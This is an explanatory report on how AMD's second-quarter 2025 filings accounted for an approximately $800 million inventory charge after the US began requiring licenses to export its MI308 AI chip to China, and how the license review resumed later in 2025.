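# AMD's $800 million charge for MI308 export controls in its second-quarter 2025 report

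## The April 2025 license requirement and AMD's first estimate

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to export the MI308, an artificial intelligence chip from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), to China. AMD warned investors on April 16 that the requirement might cost it up to about $800 million. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its unaudited report to the Securities and Exchange Commission for the quarter that ended on June 28, includes charges of about that size.

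AMD is a California company that designs processors for personal computers, game consoles and data centers, and pays other companies to manufacture them. Its data center AI chips, sold under the name Instinct, are graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs were first used to draw images on screens and now do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Nvidia dominates this market. AMD began to challenge it seriously with the MI300 family, launched in December 2023. The MI308 is the chip in that family that AMD adapted for China.

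### Why AMD made a weaker chip

The MI308 exists because of earlier export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules on exports of sensitive technology and decides whether to license particular exports that the rules otherwise bar. In 2022 it stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their most powerful AI chips to China, and in October 2023 it tightened the rules. According to *AMD, like Nvidia, tried to make a weaker chip* (Lee and Hawkins, 2024), the stated worry was that China's military would gain an edge from AI models built on American hardware.

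The October 2023 rules restrict exports by product and destination. Class 3A090 covers high-performance chips, and class 4A090 covers computers and components that contain them. BIS sorts countries into groups, and China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025) names Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria among the other members. A company needs a license to send goods in either class to these countries, or to a customer elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in one of them. The ownership test matters because a Chinese firm can rent or build a data center in Malaysia. In 2026, BIS issued guidance on how this part of the rules applies to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (Quartz, 2026).

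Chips below the performance thresholds did not need a license. AMD and Nvidia both designed products to stay below them, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes $800M haircut* (2025). Nvidia's was the H20, and AMD's was the MI308, which was built to meet the thresholds then in force, according to Quartz's *The new bottleneck in the AI race*.

AMD was late to develop reduced chips for China. It had a much smaller share of the Chinese AI chip market than Nvidia, and in 2022 it told investors that it expected no material effect from the first controls. By the end of 2023 it had a competitive product and more reason to pursue sales there. Its first known attempt was a reduced chip that people familiar with the matter called the MI309. They told Lee and Hawkins that AMD had asked the Commerce Department to clear the chip, and that officials found it still too powerful to sell without a license.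 BIS declined to comment. It is unclear how the MI309 relates to the MI308, but AMD later sold the MI308 in China in quantities large enough to affect its forecasts.

AMD knew that designing a chip below the published limits offered only limited protection from export controls. In its 10-Q for the first quarter of 2025, AMD (2025) told investors it had "no assurances" that BIS would agree such products fell outside the controls, or that later rules would not restrict them. When AMD published the filing, the April 2025 license requirement had already restricted the MI308.

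### The new requirement

The April 2025 requirement applies to MI308 shipments to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the other D:5 countries. As under the October 2023 rules, AMD also needs a license to ship to a company elsewhere if that company's headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those countries.

BIS appears to have imposed the license requirement through private "is informed" letters to Nvidia and AMD, according to *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025), from the law firm Miller & Chevalier. In such a letter, a BIS official tells a company that a type of export carries an unacceptable risk, for instance that someone will divert the goods to a forbidden use. Under BIS's regulations, this notice is enough to create a license requirement for the recipient, so BIS doesn't have to draft a general rule first. The firm's lawyers thought BIS probably chose this route for speed,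 to stop Chinese buyers from stockpiling chips while the agency worked out a new policy.

Because the license requirement came in a private letter, outsiders know its terms only from the companies' filings and one emailed statement from a Commerce Department spokesperson. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) quoted the spokesperson as saying the department was "issuing new export licensing requirements on the Nvidia H20, AMD MI308, and their equivalents."

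Nvidia disclosed more about its notice than AMD did. Nvidia (2025) reported that the government informed it of the requirement on April 9 and told it on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia's notice also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast the chip exchanges data with its memory), its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips), or a combination of the two. These criteria partly clarify what "equivalents" means. They also differ from the earlier thresholds, which were based mainly on computing power.

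AMD disclosed no such criterion, nor the date on which the government notified it. *Government imposes export license requirement on AMD's MI308 chips to China*, an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures, labels the requirement "firm-specific" and dates it April 15. AMD finished working out what the requirement meant for it on that day, so the notice may well have arrived earlier.

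### The first estimate

A Form 8-K is the short report in which a listed company discloses an important event between its regular reports. In its *Form 8-K* (2025), which its general counsel signed on April 16, AMD told shareholders that it had completed an "initial assessment" of the license requirement on April 15 and that the requirement applied to the MI308. AMD expected to apply for licenses, with "no assurance that licenses will be granted". It also expected that the control might lead to charges of "up to approximately $800 million" for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves.

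An inventory charge is a cost that a company books when its stock is worth less than it paid for it, as can happen when it cannot ship a chip to the country it was designed for. Purchase commitments are binding promises to buy from suppliers. AMD had $8.2 billion of these at the end of March, mainly for wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut), substrates (the bases on which chips are mounted), and services such as software and cloud computing. It could not cancel them without heavy penalties. Reserves are amounts that a company sets aside in its accounts for expected losses, in this case on the chips and the supplier orders.

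The orders matter because AI chips take a long time to make. In May, AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, told analysts that the company had to start wafers immediately for products it would sell in the third and fourth quarters. A license requirement that arrives without warning in April therefore strands chips still in production as well as finished ones.

The figure was a rough upper limit. AMD did not say how many chips it covered or how the amount was split between inventory and supplier orders, and it did not yet estimate lost sales. It had little basis for a more precise figure because the size of the loss depended on licenses it had not yet applied for.

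AMD's share price fell before the company filed its first estimate of the charge. On the evening of April 15, after Nvidia disclosed the restriction on its H20 chip and a charge of its own, the Commerce Department confirmed that the MI308 was covered too. AMD's shares dropped 7% in after-hours trading according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld, Reuters), and 7.6% according to Fortune (2025). Investors were reacting to the loss of the Chinese market for the chip and had to guess at the cost.

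### Why the first quarter carried no charge

AMD's first quarter ended on March 29, seventeen days before the company completed its assessment. US accounting rules require a company to adjust a quarter's figures for later news about conditions that existed when the quarter ended, but only to describe later events that create new conditions. On March 29 AMD could still ship the MI308 to China, and the chips were worth what the accounts showed, so AMD described the control in a note on "subsequent events" and left its first-quarter figures unchanged. Nvidia's quarter ran until April 27, so its charge fell in that quarter.

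AMD changed the wording slightly in its first-quarter 10-Q. It dropped "up to" and described the charges as "approximately $800 million in inventory and related reserves", and it did not mention purchase commitments separately. Dropping "up to" suggests that AMD had come to see the full amount as the likely outcome. Leaving out purchase commitments may only be shorthand, since reserves can cover supplier orders as well as stock.

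### The May 2025 guidance

AMD (2025) announced its first-quarter results on May 6 and forecast second-quarter revenue of about $7.4 billion, plus or minus $300 million. It also forecast a gross margin of 43%, meaning the share of revenue left after the cost of sales. The margin would have been about 54% without the $800 million charge, which was just under 11% of the forecast revenue.

Both margins are non-GAAP figures, which leave out certain items that are included under US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Companies often use such figures to exclude unusual losses, as AMD did in early 2024 with a $65 million loss of inventory at a contract manufacturer. This time AMD included the charge in its headline margin and also gave the margin without it.

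Hu estimated the lost sales on the call with analysts, as recorded in MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The license requirement would reduce second-quarter revenue by about $700 million, which the $7.4 billion forecast already included, and full-year 2025 revenue by about $1.5 billion. By comparison, AMD's entire data center business had brought in $3.7 billion in the first quarter. Lisa Su, the chief executive, said nearly all of the remaining loss would fall in the third quarter. Very little would fall in the fourth, because AMD had always planned that quarter around its next generation of chips, the MI350 series, and customers outside China.

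Subtracting $700 million from $1.5 billion leaves $800 million in revenue that AMD expected to lose from later sales. This matches the $800 million charge by coincidence. The charge is the cost of chips and materials that AMD had already bought or promised to buy.

Su called the China loss a "headwind" but "well contained". She still expected data center GPU sales to grow by a strong double-digit percentage over the year, though not in the second quarter. Hu added that the MI308's margin was at the low end of AMD's data center GPUs, so losing those sales would slightly raise the company's average margin. AMD would still lose the profit on $1.5 billion of sales.

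All these estimates assumed that AMD would sell no MI308s in China for the rest of the year. The assumption was prudent in May, but the government resumed reviewing license applications in July.

### The case for the control and the case against

The Commerce Department publicly justified the control in general terms. Its spokesperson said the department was acting on "the President's directive to safeguard our national and economic security", apparently referring to a January 2025 memorandum in which President Trump had told agencies to review export controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had testified that month that the US should keep China from obtaining American technology that would advance its AI. Several members of Congress and the AI company Anthropic had called for restrictions on the H20 and similar chips.

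According to Nvidia's filing, the government said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". Nellis and Freifeld explained that the H20, a deliberately weakened chip, computes more slowly than Nvidia's best products but still exchanges data at high speed with memory and other chips, which is necessary for joining thousands of chips into one machine. That speed also makes the H20 competitive at inference, the work of answering users' requests once a model is trained.

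The US had restricted sales of chips for Chinese supercomputers since 2022. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the restriction was not working. It wrote that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach of existing controls". If that is right, a rule about how buyers use a chip does little once the chip is in China, and the US would do better to stop the chip at the border.

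This evidence concerned Nvidia's chip, and the government offered no public example of an MI308 in a Chinese supercomputer. The reasoning still applies fairly well to the MI308, because AMD promotes its chips for the same qualities. On the May call, Su described the memory capacity and bandwidth of the Instinct line as "industry leading".

AMD objected to the controls in the risk factors section of its 10-Q. It wrote that restricting sales to China makes it "easier for our China-based competitors" to introduce rival chips, which reduces Chinese customers' need for AMD's. It also wrote that the controls put AMD at a disadvantage against "domestic Chinese competitors and other unrestricted companies." These statements are warnings to investors, not a full argument about policy. Su was milder on the call, saying AMD had "always expected" some limit on sales of leading GPUs to China. She directed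 her advocacy at the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate rule that would have restricted chip sales to much of the rest of the world.

Nvidia declined in April to comment beyond its filing. By August 2025, the Trump administration was offering to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia made a similar complaint about competitors that month, warning that such a demand could "harm our competitive position and benefit competitors that are not subject to such arrangements" (Fortune, 2025).

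AMD's argument is about what happens later if Chinese buyers who cannot get American chips pay for the development of Chinese ones, so it does not answer the point about supercomputers. The timing also somewhat weakens the argument. In March 2024, when Nvidia could still sell reduced models in China, Lee and Hawkins reported that Huawei was already developing its own AI chips. The April 2025 requirement therefore did not start that effort, though it did remove two products that Huawei would otherwise have had to compete with.

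## What the second-quarter accounts recorded

AMD recorded a cost of about $800 million in the second quarter of 2025 because of the license requirement. US accounting rules require a company to lower the recorded value of its chips when it can no longer sell them for what they cost. The government did not fine AMD or collect a fee.

### How an export ban becomes a cost

Unsold chips are an asset, and under ASC 330, the inventory section of the US accounting code, a company first records its inventory at what it paid to buy or make it. Inventory includes raw materials and work in process (goods partway through manufacture) as well as finished products. The company then has to check whether the inventory is still worth the recorded amount. *Inventory* (2025), a handbook from the accounting firm KPMG, advises doing so at least at every reporting date, which for AMD means every quarter.

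The check compares cost with net realizable value. Journal of Accountancy defines the latter as the expected selling price in the ordinary course of business, minus the predictable costs of finishing, selling and delivering the goods. The company carries the stock at the lower figure. If net realizable value has dropped below cost, Lumen Learning's *Lower of Cost versus Net Realizable Value* describes the difference as "a loss in earnings in the period in which it occurs".

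Suppose, with invented figures, that a half-finished chip has cost $6,000 so far, will cost another $2,000 to finish and deliver, and has a Chinese customer who will pay $12,000. Its net realizable value is $10,000, so it stays in the accounts at $6,000. If the Chinese customer drops out and the best remaining offer is $3,000, net realizable value falls to $1,000 and the company books a loss of $5,000. If there is no buyer, the company loses the full $6,000.

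KPMG's examples of warning signs include obsolescence, departing customers and more stock than a company can sell. An export ban on a chip designed for one country causes the last two, though KPMG doesn't list export bans themselves. ASC 330 allows companies to test stock item by item or in groups, and testing item by item is most common. AMD could therefore sell record numbers of server processors and still have to write down the MI308.

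According to its annual report for 2024, AMD assesses the value of its inventory by comparing what it holds, and the purchase orders it cannot cancel, with the demand it forecasts. When it judges inventory obsolete, it records a reserve for the full cost. AMD lists inventory valuation among the estimates that require its most "difficult, subjective and complex judgments", because the valuation depends on what it expects to sell.

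The same policy covers binding orders to suppliers. If AMD must pay for wafers that will become unsellable chips, it has in effect lost the money before the wafers arrive. ASC 330 therefore requires companies to record expected losses on firm orders much as they record losses on inventory. They record the loss on an unfilled order as a liability rather than as a reduction in an asset.

Under the SEC's *Topic 5*, guidance from its accounting staff, a write-down also creates "a new cost basis that subsequently cannot be marked up" if circumstances improve. Any benefit appears only if the company later sells the goods, when it records the revenue with little or no cost against it.

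KPMG mentions an exception for quarterly accounts that lets a company leave out a temporary decline, meaning one it expects to reverse within the fiscal year. AMD had weak grounds for using it because on June 28 it had no license to ship the MI308 to China. After the quarter ended, the Commerce Department told AMD that it was moving forward with its review of the company's applications, but this did not give AMD a license.

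### Where the charge appears in the 10-Q

AMD included the charge in cost of sales, the income statement line for what a company spends on the products it sells, rather than listing it separately. Cost of sales rose by $915 million, from $3,451 million in the first quarter to $4,366 million in the second, while revenue rose by $247 million.

AMD recorded about $800 million of "inventory and related charges" in cost of sales because of the export control on the MI308, according to Note 3 to the accounts.

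The charge also appears in the results of the Data Center segment, which sells AI chips and server processors. The segment had revenue of $3,240 million and costs of $3,395 million, leaving an operating loss of $155 million. AMD treated the charge as a cost of running that business, though it could conceivably have put it in "All Other", a category for costs that its chief executive does not consider when judging how a business performed. AMD put the contract manufacturer's inventory loss in that category in 2024.

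In its discussion of gross margin, AMD names the charge as the main reason the GAAP figure fell to 40%, from 49% a year earlier. In its risk factor on export rules, AMD warns that it has taken charges "which we may be unable to recover if licenses are not granted," a point the accounts do not mention. This implies that it might recover some of the money if licenses are granted. It would have to do so by selling the chips, because accounting rules bar it from writing the stock back up.

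### A single figure with no breakdown

AMD described the charge less specifically as it became more certain. In the April 8-K, AMD listed inventory, purchase commitments and reserves, but in May it left out purchase commitments. The second-quarter 10-Q mentions only "inventory and related charges". None of these descriptions gives an amount for any component.

The word "related" probably still covers some supplier orders. AMD's policy requires a reserve for binding orders of obsolete stock, and AI chips take so long to make that AMD very likely had MI308 orders outstanding with suppliers in April. The note on commitments gives a total of $9,438 million in binding purchases at the end of June but doesn't show how much of it was for the MI308.

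AMD came closest to breaking down the charge on its August 5 call with analysts. According to the transcript (AMD, 2025), Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo asked whether the $800 million included finished chips and whether AMD would reverse any of the charge once it had a license. Jean Hu replied that most of it was work in process and that AMD had no finished chips in stock that it could ship immediately. She did not answer the question about a reversal.

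The balance sheet is consistent with her answer but is only weak evidence for it. Between December and June, AMD's finished goods grew from $1,094 million to $1,871 million and its raw materials from $351 million to $639 million. Work in process was the only category to shrink, from $4,289 million to $4,167 million.

AMD would normally record a large reserve for supplier orders as a liability, most likely under "other accrued expenses and liabilities", which rose by $461 million over the same six months. But AMD's accrued liabilities in June also included $396 million that it might still owe the former owners of ZT Systems, a data center equipment maker it bought in March. That sum probably belongs to the same line and would explain most of the increase. The reserve may therefore have been fairly small, unless AMD recorded it elsewhere or other items in the line fell. By June AMD may also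 have taken delivery of some of what it had on order in April, which would have turned commitments into inventory.

### Profits and margins without the charge

Revenue for the quarter was $7,685 million and GAAP gross profit was $3,059 million, or 40% of revenue. In its results announcement, AMD (2025) also reported a non-GAAP gross profit of $3,326 million, or 43%, which adds back $267 million of items that the company leaves out every quarter. Of that, $260 million is amortization of acquired intangibles, the gradual write-off of technology that AMD obtained by buying other companies.

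This headline figure still includes the MI308 charge. In a separate table, AMD removed the charge by adding back $800 million, which gives an "adjusted non-GAAP" figure of $4,126 million, or 54%. Both margins match the forecast AMD made in May.

| $ million, except margins and per-share figures | As reported | Without the charge |
|---|---|---|
| GAAP gross profit | 3,059 | 3,859 |
| GAAP gross margin | 40% | 50% |
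| Non-GAAP gross profit | 3,326 | 4,126 |
| Non-GAAP gross margin | 43% | 54% |
| Data Center operating profit (loss) | (155) | 645 |
| Company operating profit (loss) | (134) | 666 |
| Non-GAAP earnings per share | $0.48 | $0.91 |

Only the non-GAAP gross profit and margin in the right-hand column come from AMD's table. The other figures come from adding back the charge, and they are approximate because AMD gives the charge as "approximately $800 million".

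Lisa Su told analysts that the quarter was the sixth in a row in which AMD's gross margin had grown from a year earlier. That is true if the charge is excluded, since the margin then rose from 53% to 54%. AMD's standard non-GAAP margin, which includes the charge, fell ten points to 43%. The 54% figure is a better guide to what AMD earns on the chips it can sell, and the 43% figure to how the company did that quarter.

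Without the $800 million charge, both Data Center and AMD as a whole would have reported an operating profit. Data Center's would have been $645 million, still $98 million less than a year earlier, even though the segment's revenue had grown by 14%. AMD attributes the segment's decline to higher research and development spending as well as the charge. The $645 million leaves out the profit on MI308s that AMD would otherwise have sold in the quarter, so it is not an estimate of what Data Center would have earned without the export control.

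Hu told analysts that the charge reduced earnings per share by about $0.43. AMD applied a fixed 13% tax rate to its non-GAAP results in 2025, so an $800 million cost reduces after-tax profit by 87% of that amount, or $696 million. Dividing this by AMD's 1,630 million diluted shares, which include shares it may have to issue to employees, gives $0.427, which rounds to Hu's figure.

AMD uses a 13% tax rate to make quarters comparable, and it did not disclose how much the charge reduced its taxes. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, the same calculation would give $0.39 a share.

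### Why AMD still reported a net profit

AMD lost $134 million on its operations but reported net income of $872 million, more than three times the $265 million of a year earlier. The profit came largely from a tax benefit of $834 million, where a company would normally record a tax expense. Before tax, AMD had a loss of $74 million, after $38 million of interest expense and $98 million of other income, mainly from investments.

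Nearly all of this benefit came from money AMD had reserved in case the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) rejected its treatment of "dual consolidated losses", which are losses that a company might be able to deduct in both the United States and another country. US law restricts the practice and requires companies to make certain filings. The IRS can excuse a company that had reasonable cause for failing to make them, and it granted AMD this relief in April 2025. AMD no longer needed the reserve and released $853 million of it into profit. The release was unrelated to the MI308, but it fell in the same quarter as the charge and was slightly larger.

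AMD's continuing businesses earned $768 million, including $8 million from joint ventures. The remaining $104 million of AMD's profit came from discontinued operations, the ZT Systems manufacturing arm that AMD had already agreed to sell. Without the tax release, AMD would have made about $19 million in total, and its continuing businesses would have lost about $85 million.

AMD's non-GAAP figures exclude both the tax release and the discontinued business. Non-GAAP net income is much higher than GAAP net income in most quarters, but these exclusions made it lower in the second quarter, at $781 million. That was 31% less than a year earlier. An investor who looked only at GAAP net income would have seen a very good quarter and would not have known about the charge.

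### What the cash flow statement shows

Writing down inventory uses no cash, because the company pays its suppliers separately, before or after the write-down. A cash flow statement starts from net income and adds back such costs, often on separate lines. AMD added back the contract manufacturer's loss on a $65 million line in the 2024 column, but the 2025 column has no line for the MI308 charge, which was about twelve times as large.

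AMD most likely included the charge in the cash flow line for changes in inventories, an outflow of $943 million over six months. That equals the increase in inventory on the balance sheet, from $5,734 million to $6,677 million, and the June balance is net of the write-down. If the whole charge was a write-down of inventory, AMD must have added about $1,743 million of inventory and then written off $800 million. Any part of the charge that covered supplier orders would instead be among the changes in liabilities.

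The cash flow statement shows that booking the charge did not drain AMD's cash. On the August call, Hu reported $1.5 billion of operating cash flow from continuing businesses in the quarter and record free cash flow of $1.2 billion. But AMD had paid for the chips or was going to. Su put the lead time for Instinct chips at eight or nine months, so AMD had probably paid for part of the work before the government imposed the requirement. The statement does not show how much AMD paid, when it paid, or what it still owed.

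### Nvidia's larger charge for the H20

Nvidia had the same problem with its H20 chip on a larger scale. NBC Miami reported that Nvidia warned in April of a charge of about $5.5 billion. The charge applied to the first quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2026, according to Wccftech's *After NVIDIA, AMD Discloses a Significant Hit*. That quarter ended two months before AMD's second quarter.

In May, Nvidia reported a charge of $4.5 billion, about $1 billion less than it had expected because, it said, it had been able to reuse some of the materials. The charge was about 10% of its $44.1 billion revenue for the quarter, almost the same share as at AMD. As AMD later did, Nvidia reported a non-GAAP gross margin that included the charge, 61.0%, and separately gave the figure without it, 71.3%.

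The two companies differed much more in how easily they could absorb the loss. Nvidia made an operating profit of more than $21 billion that quarter, whereas the charge pushed AMD into an operating loss. AMD's $800 million charge was about half of its 2024 net income of $1.6 billion. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge was about 6% of the $72.9 billion it earned in its previous fiscal year.

Nvidia also disclosed somewhat more than AMD. It attributed its charge to excess inventory and purchase obligations, and it explained why the charge differed from its estimate. AMD's charge was at the top of its April estimate, and AMD did not say whether it had tried to reuse any MI308 materials.

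## The missing China sales and the restart of license reviews

Besides taking the $800 million charge, AMD lost sales to Chinese customers. Those lost sales have no line on its income statement, which records only the sales it made.

Adding the charge to the lost revenue would overstate the damage because it would count the cost of the chips twice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a finished chip cost AMD $7,000 and a Chinese customer would have paid $12,000 for it. AMD would have earned $5,000 by selling the chip but loses $7,000 by writing it off, so it is $12,000 worse off. Adding the $7,000 charge to the $12,000 of lost revenue would give $19,000.

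### What the revenue figures show

On AMD's August 5 call, Lisa Su said the export controls had "effectively eliminated" MI308 sales to China. The quarter began on March 30, about two weeks before AMD finished assessing the license requirement, so AMD may have shipped a few chips early on. It reported no such sales and did not disclose MI308 revenue for the first quarter.

Data Center revenue fell by $434 million, or 12%, from $3,674 million in the first quarter to $3,240 million in the second. Jean Hu attributed the fall to the controls on the MI308. The lost MI308 sales can't be read directly from that figure, because the segment also sells server processors, which had record sales, and any growth there would have offset part of the loss.

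Sales of AMD's other AI chips also affected the total. AMD was moving to the MI350 series, which entered volume production in June, with only some shipments that month. Customers may have held off buying older chips while they waited. Su cited both this transition and the export controls to explain why AI chip revenue had fallen from a year earlier.

Many combinations of sales changes could produce the same drop. If server processor sales grew by $200 million and sales of other AI chips were flat, MI308 sales must have fallen by $634 million. If server processor sales grew by the same amount but sales of other AI chips fell by $200 million, MI308 sales fell by $434 million. AMD did not publish any of these components. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, suggested on the call that AI chip revenue had been a little over $1 billion, and Su neither confirmed nor corrected the figure.

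AMD's Data Center revenue grew by $406 million from the second quarter of 2024 even though AI chip revenue fell. The rest of the segment, which is mostly server processors, must therefore have grown by more than that.

AMD's total revenue of $7,685 million was $285 million above the midpoint of its forecast. The forecast already left out about $700 million of MI308 sales, and AMD beat it because other products sold better than expected. Client and Gaming, the segment for personal computer and console chips, grew by $680 million from the first quarter, which more than made up for the fall in Data Center. If the May estimate of lost sales was right, AMD's revenue would have been about $8.4 billion without the new license requirement. AMD did not update that estimate in August.

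The 10-Q has no separate revenue figure for China, so its geographic split can't be used to measure the lost MI308 sales. AMD reported that international sales made up 71% of second-quarter revenue, and its six-month figures imply about 67% for the first quarter. The share rose even though MI308 sales to China fell almost to zero, because growth elsewhere outweighed the loss.

### The July notice

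According to Bloomberg Law's *AMD Says It Will Restart MI308 Sales to China After US Review* (2025), the Trump administration had insisted for weeks that its curbs on chip sales to China were not up for discussion. The administration changed course in mid-July. On July 14, Nvidia announced that US officials had told the company they would grant licenses for the H20. The next day, an AMD spokesman said the Commerce Department had told AMD that its MI308 license applications would move forward for review.

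AMD did not say which official gave the notice, in what form, or on what date. Su told analysts on August 5 that it had come "earlier this quarter". AMD's third quarter began on June 29, so the department must have given the notice between then and July 15.

The Japan Times reported that Nvidia was still filing its license applications and that the government had assured it that it would receive licenses soon. AMD seems to have been further along, since its applications were already with the department, but it reported only that the review would go ahead.

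Press coverage blurred this difference. Bloomberg Law wrote that the US had said it would approve AMD's sales, although the spokesman's statement in the same article mentioned only a review. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia, AMD to Resume AI Chip Sales to China in US Reversal* (2025) likewise reported that both companies had received assurances of approval. Officials may have told AMD more in private than it disclosed. According to RTTNews' *AMD To Resume AI Chip Shipments To China*, AMD said it would start shipping once it had the approvals and praised the administration's progress in trade negotiations. Its shares rose more than 6% that day.

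### Why the government changed course

Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave two explanations for the reversal, the first of which was a trade bargain. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he said on July 15, according to The Japan Times. He was referring to an agreement to restart shipments from China to American manufacturers of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. On July 23 he said the US had offered to remove the controls on the H20 if China loosened its restrictions on magnet exports, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. China had stopped exporting rare earths entirely in retaliation for Trump's tariffs, and Fortune (2025) judged that this pressure likely played a role in the reversal.

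Lutnick's other explanation was that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. According to Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*, he described the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and said China was quite capable of building its own. Fortune reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a related argument in August, saying he did not want Huawei to spread Chinese technology through emerging markets and make it the standard.

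Neither explanation directly addresses the government's April concern that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The H20 was still just as useful for that purpose. Lutnick came closest when he said the H20 was now comparable to Huawei's best chip, since China gains less from buying a chip it can already match. But he was talking about the H20, and these officials did not publicly make a separate case for the MI308. The trade bargain probably explains more of the timing, because the administration reversed its position as relations with China were improving. AMD's chip seems to have benefited from a decision that was mainly about Nvidia's.

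### How the government reviews a license application

An exporter's application to BIS describes the product, its quantity and value, the buyer, the end user and the intended use. A 1995 executive order sets the usual procedure. Within nine days BIS makes an initial check and either acts on the application or refers it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review it and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If the departments disagree, a committee chaired by Commerce takes up the case, and a department that objects to the outcome can appeal to more senior officials and ultimately to the president.

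The whole process is supposed to take no more than 90 days, but some time doesn't count toward that limit, such as time BIS spends waiting for more information from the applicant. BIS can approve the application, approve it with conditions, deny it, or return it without a decision.

The result of a license review also depends on the standard that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies. BIS presumes it will deny licenses for some exports and reviews others case by case. In January 2026, for instance, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would review exports of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case if applicants met certain security requirements. In August 2025, AMD did not disclose which standard applied to its MI308 applications.

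AMD learned from the July notice that its applications were moving through this process. The license requirement remained, although Becher (2025) described it as removed in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. BIS still had to approve AMD's exports and could refuse or attach conditions.

The department's promise to move forward suggests that the applications had stalled. AMD had said in April that it expected to apply, but it did not disclose when it applied, so it is impossible to tell whether the 90 days had already run out.

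A license does not guarantee delivery. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), a congressional committee found that companies had sought permission to send 3.4 million AI chips to China. The Commerce Department approved about a quarter of them, but it was unclear how many of those had reached the country.

### AMD's forecast and its unfinished chips

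On August 5, AMD forecast third-quarter revenue of about $8.7 billion, plus or minus $300 million, and a non-GAAP gross margin of about 54%. The forecast included no revenue from MI308 shipments to China because the government was still reviewing AMD's license applications. The midpoint was about $1 billion above second-quarter revenue, and Hu said most of the increase would come from the MI355, a chip in the MI350 series.

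Su said AMD expected to resume MI308 shipments as the government approved licenses, "subject to end customer demand and supply chain readiness". The supply condition mattered because most of the chips were unfinished. Thomas O'Malley of Barclays asked what AMD had in inventory and how future MI308 sales would compare with the lost revenue it had estimated in May. Su gave no sales figure but said the unfinished chips would take "a couple of quarters to run through".

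In this answer, running through the inventory could mean finishing the chips, or finishing and selling them. Su and Hu did not say how many chips there were or how close the chips were to completion. A couple of quarters is somewhat less than the full lead time of eight or nine months, which is plausible for chips that were already partly made.

Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked whether MI308 sales could return to $800 million as soon as AMD had a license. Su said sales would take time to build and that she didn't expect much in the third quarter, which was already more than a month old. On her timetable, most of the revenue from a license granted in August would have come in late 2025 or early 2026.

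AMD also needed its suppliers to finish the work. In the 10-Q, AMD warned that some of its manufacturers do not have to supply more than it has already ordered. The suppliers were also preparing for a steep increase in MI350 production. If the MI308 and MI350 needed the same capacity, AMD would have had to choose between them, and the MI350 had customers who did not need a license from BIS.

Chinese demand was uncertain too. AMD generally lets customers cancel orders for standard products more than 30 days before shipment without significant fees, so buyers who had wanted the MI308 in April may have been free to buy elsewhere. The Chinese government could also discourage purchases. In late July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in the H20, according to S&P Global. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors allowing remote control. The dispute did not involve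 AMD, but it suggested that U.S. approval might not be enough to revive sales.

Su nevertheless told analysts that AMD was in a better position than it had been 90 days earlier, in May, and that it wanted to serve the Chinese market with the MI308.

### What AMD left out of the 10-Q

AMD issued its results announcement, held its call and signed its 10-Q on the same day, but described the licenses differently in each. In the announcement, AMD said its applications were under review. On the call, Su added that the Commerce Department had told AMD it was moving forward, and that AMD expected to resume shipments.

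In the 10-Q, AMD did not mention the July notice or its applications for MI308 licenses. It wrote only that it had "no assurance" of receiving the licenses "in a timely fashion or at all", a warning that appears in both a risk factor about orders and shipments and the risk factor about export rules. AMD also cautioned that BIS might be slow to act on any license application or might impose "burdensome conditions that we cannot or decide not to fulfill".

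AMD also did not discuss the lost sales in the 10-Q's section on revenue, where it attributed Data Center's growth from a year earlier to server processors without mentioning the MI308. In the results announcement, it said the same growth more than offset problems with MI308 shipments.

AMD likely left the July notice out of the 10-Q because risk factors exist to warn investors about what could go wrong, and the notice did not change any figure in the second-quarter accounts. AMD also left out its third-quarter revenue forecast. Timing alone does not explain the notice's omission, since the 10-Q includes other information from after the quarter ended, such as a tax law enacted on July 4 and the number of AMD's shares outstanding on July 30. The warning about licenses was still accurate on August 5, but investors could learn that the government was reviewing AMD's applications only from the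 announcement or the call.

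## What became of the chips and the write-down

AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the fourth quarter of 2025, the first such sales it reported after the April license requirement. In the same quarter it released about $360 million of the reserves it had booked in the spring, which cut the net charge for the year from $800 million to about $440 million. AMD expected about $100 million of further sales in early 2026. Its results announcement that summer mentioned the MI308 only in footnotes about the 2025 charge.

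### Licenses without sales

AMD (2025) reported no revenue from MI308 shipments to China in the third quarter of 2025, as it had forecast. Total revenue was still $9,246 million, $546 million above the midpoint of its August forecast.

AMD had some of its licenses when it announced these results on November 4. Lisa Su told analysts that the situation was still fluid and that AMD was studying how much Chinese customers wanted, according to TrendForce. She said AMD had work in process ready to supply the market if it opened. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that AMD had left MI308 shipments out of its fourth-quarter forecast even though the US government had approved them.

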